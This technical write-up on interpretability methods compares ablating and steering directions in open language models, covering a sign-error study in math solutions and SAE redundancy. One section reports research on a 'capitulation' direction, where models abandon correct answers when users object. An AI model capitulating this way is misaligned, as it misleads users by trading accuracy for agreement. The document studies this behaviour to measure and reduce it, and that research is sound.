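*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar, 2026) also shows why it helps to split the results of removing a direction into groups. In this paper, "sign" means the plus or minus that a model writes in a calculation. The researchers collected solutions from five open models to problems involving 4×4 determinants and integration by parts. Some solutions were correct, and the others went wrong because of a single incorrect sign.

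They built a direction d from the weights that turn the model's final activation into token scores, subtracting the vector for "+" from the vector for "−". Moving along d therefore favours a minus over a plus. They then replayed each solution up to the sign in question and changed the output h of selected late layers:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α to 1 removes the component along d. The main results use an α of 3, which goes beyond pure ablation by reversing the component's sign and doubling its size. For example, a component of +5 becomes −10, and a component of −3 becomes +6.

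The table shows how often the edit changed which sign the model preferred in the determinant problems.

| Model | Wrong minus | Correct minus | Wrong plus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 55% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The edit changed correct minuses even more often than wrong ones, so the direction represents "minus" and not "mistake". If the researchers had tested only the wrong minuses, the edit would have looked like a way to correct errors in four of the five models. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because pushes of the same size along a random direction changed only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across both tasks.

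The results for plus answers depend on what the edited layers do. In Qwen, these layers push towards a minus whichever sign the model writes, so removing their contribution raised the wrong pluses' lead over a minus by 2.44 logits on average. In Llama, one of the edited layers supports whichever sign the model has already chosen. When the model writes a plus, the component of that layer's output along d is negative, so the edit pushes towards a minus. This is the same reversal as with a signed latent, and it may explain why 43% of the wrong pluses changed. It doesn't explain why none of the 72 correct pluses did, though the model may already have preferred those more strongly.

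A one-sided ablation would have to use the sign of h · d, which gives the side of the direction. That sign follows the written symbol at that layer in Llama but not in the edited layers of Qwen, so grouping by the written symbol is not the same as grouping by side.

### A control that removes a failed direction

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers took questions on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others, and defined the direction as the difference between the activations for the two outcomes.

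The researchers tested each direction on questions they hadn't used to construct it. To pass, a direction had to beat directions built from shuffled labels and reach an AUROC of at least 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen case of capitulation scored above a randomly chosen case of resistance at least 70% of the time. They then projected the validated direction out of the residual stream at every layer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

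| Model | AUROC | Change in wrong switches (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, passed | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, passed | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, failed | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The failed direction served as a control. If removing any direction made a model less likely to capitulate, removing this one should have too, but it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil take this as evidence that the effect in Qwen2.5-7B is specific to the direction removed from that model.

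The control is weak. Its interval includes −4.8, the effect of removing the successful direction, so removing the failed one could have had the same effect. It also comes from a much smaller model, which may respond differently to any edit. A better control would remove a failed or random direction from Qwen2.5-7B and move the activation equally far. The Llama result is more decisive because its interval excludes −4.8, and it shows that a direction can pass validation and still not matter much to the behaviour.

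A one-sided ablation would need a matched control for each side, because removing values near +5 moves the activation further than removing values near −3.

If capitulation lies on one side of the zero point and resistance on the other, projecting out the direction weakens both. The net fall of 4.8 points in capitulation could therefore combine a larger fall with some new capitulations. Removing only the capitulation side would separate these effects. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't try adding the direction, but they note that this should increase capitulation and that it would be informative if it didn't.

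### When other features hide the effect

The main objection to ablation is that a model may have other ways to get the same information. Danilov and colleagues give two reasons for using steering instead. An SAE may split one feature across several latents, so removing one leaves the others in place. The same information may also be available to the model at several tokens, so it may recover at one position what the experimenter removed at another. They also report that ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to, but this was a preliminary check and they give no numbers.

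For example, suppose three latents each contribute 1 to a signal for French, and a later layer makes the model continue in French whenever the total is at least 1. Removing any one latent leaves a total of 2, so the output doesn't change. Each latent looks irrelevant, but removing all three would stop the model from continuing in French.

This is a good reason to distrust the result when an ablation has no effect. It matters much less when an ablation causes damage, such as the loss of grammar in Llama and Mistral, because any backups the model had didn't prevent that damage. The natural remedy is to ablate the related latents together, at every token where they are active. Small groups might be enough. Danilov and colleagues assume, based on measurements for other SAEs, that an SAE typically splits a feature across two or three latents. Finding the right latents is probably harder.

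The mathematics study gives an example with layers instead of latents. In Qwen, removing the component along the sign direction from any one layer lowered the wrong sign's lead in determinants by at most 0.46 logits. Removing it from five selected layers together lowered the lead by 2.52, compared with 0.42 for random sets of five. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that layers compensate for one another. However, five effects of up to 0.46 could add up to 2.30, so simple addition could explain most of the result. In either case, testing only single layers would have greatly understated the group's effect.

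Joint ablation can fail too. On determinant problems, Phi-4 gave the wrong sign a median lead of 17.8 logits. Removing the component from the five selected layers lowered the average lead by only 0.19, while removing it from random sets of layers lowered the lead by 2.70. The researchers found that about 15 layers contribute to the sign in this model, but ablating many more layers didn't help much either.

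Redundancy is especially a problem for one-sided ablation because other latents may duplicate one side of the feature more than the other. If they duplicate only the positive side, only the negative ablation will affect the output. The feature will then look one-sided even though the model uses both sides.

In a signed SAE, the backup for a latent's positive side may include negative values of other latents. A latent with direction −d and value −4 contributes +4d, the same as a latent with direction d and value +4. To remove everything that pushes the activation towards +d, an experimenter has to select latents by the sign of their contribution along d, not by the sign of their values.

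Steering avoids the problem of backups because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several. But it can produce effects from a side that the model doesn't use. If steering a side has an effect and ablating it has none, the model may not use that side, or the side may have a backup. Ablating larger groups of latents is one way to find out which.

One could also check whether the result depends on the particular SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a suitable procedure for non-negative latents, in which one ablates a latent in one SAE, ablates its best match in another SAE trained from a different random starting point, and compares the changes in the model's output. With signed latents, one would do this separately for each side, after checking whether the matching latent points the other way. If it does, its negative side corresponds to the original's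 positive side. This would also test whether the same two sides stay paired from one SAE to the next.
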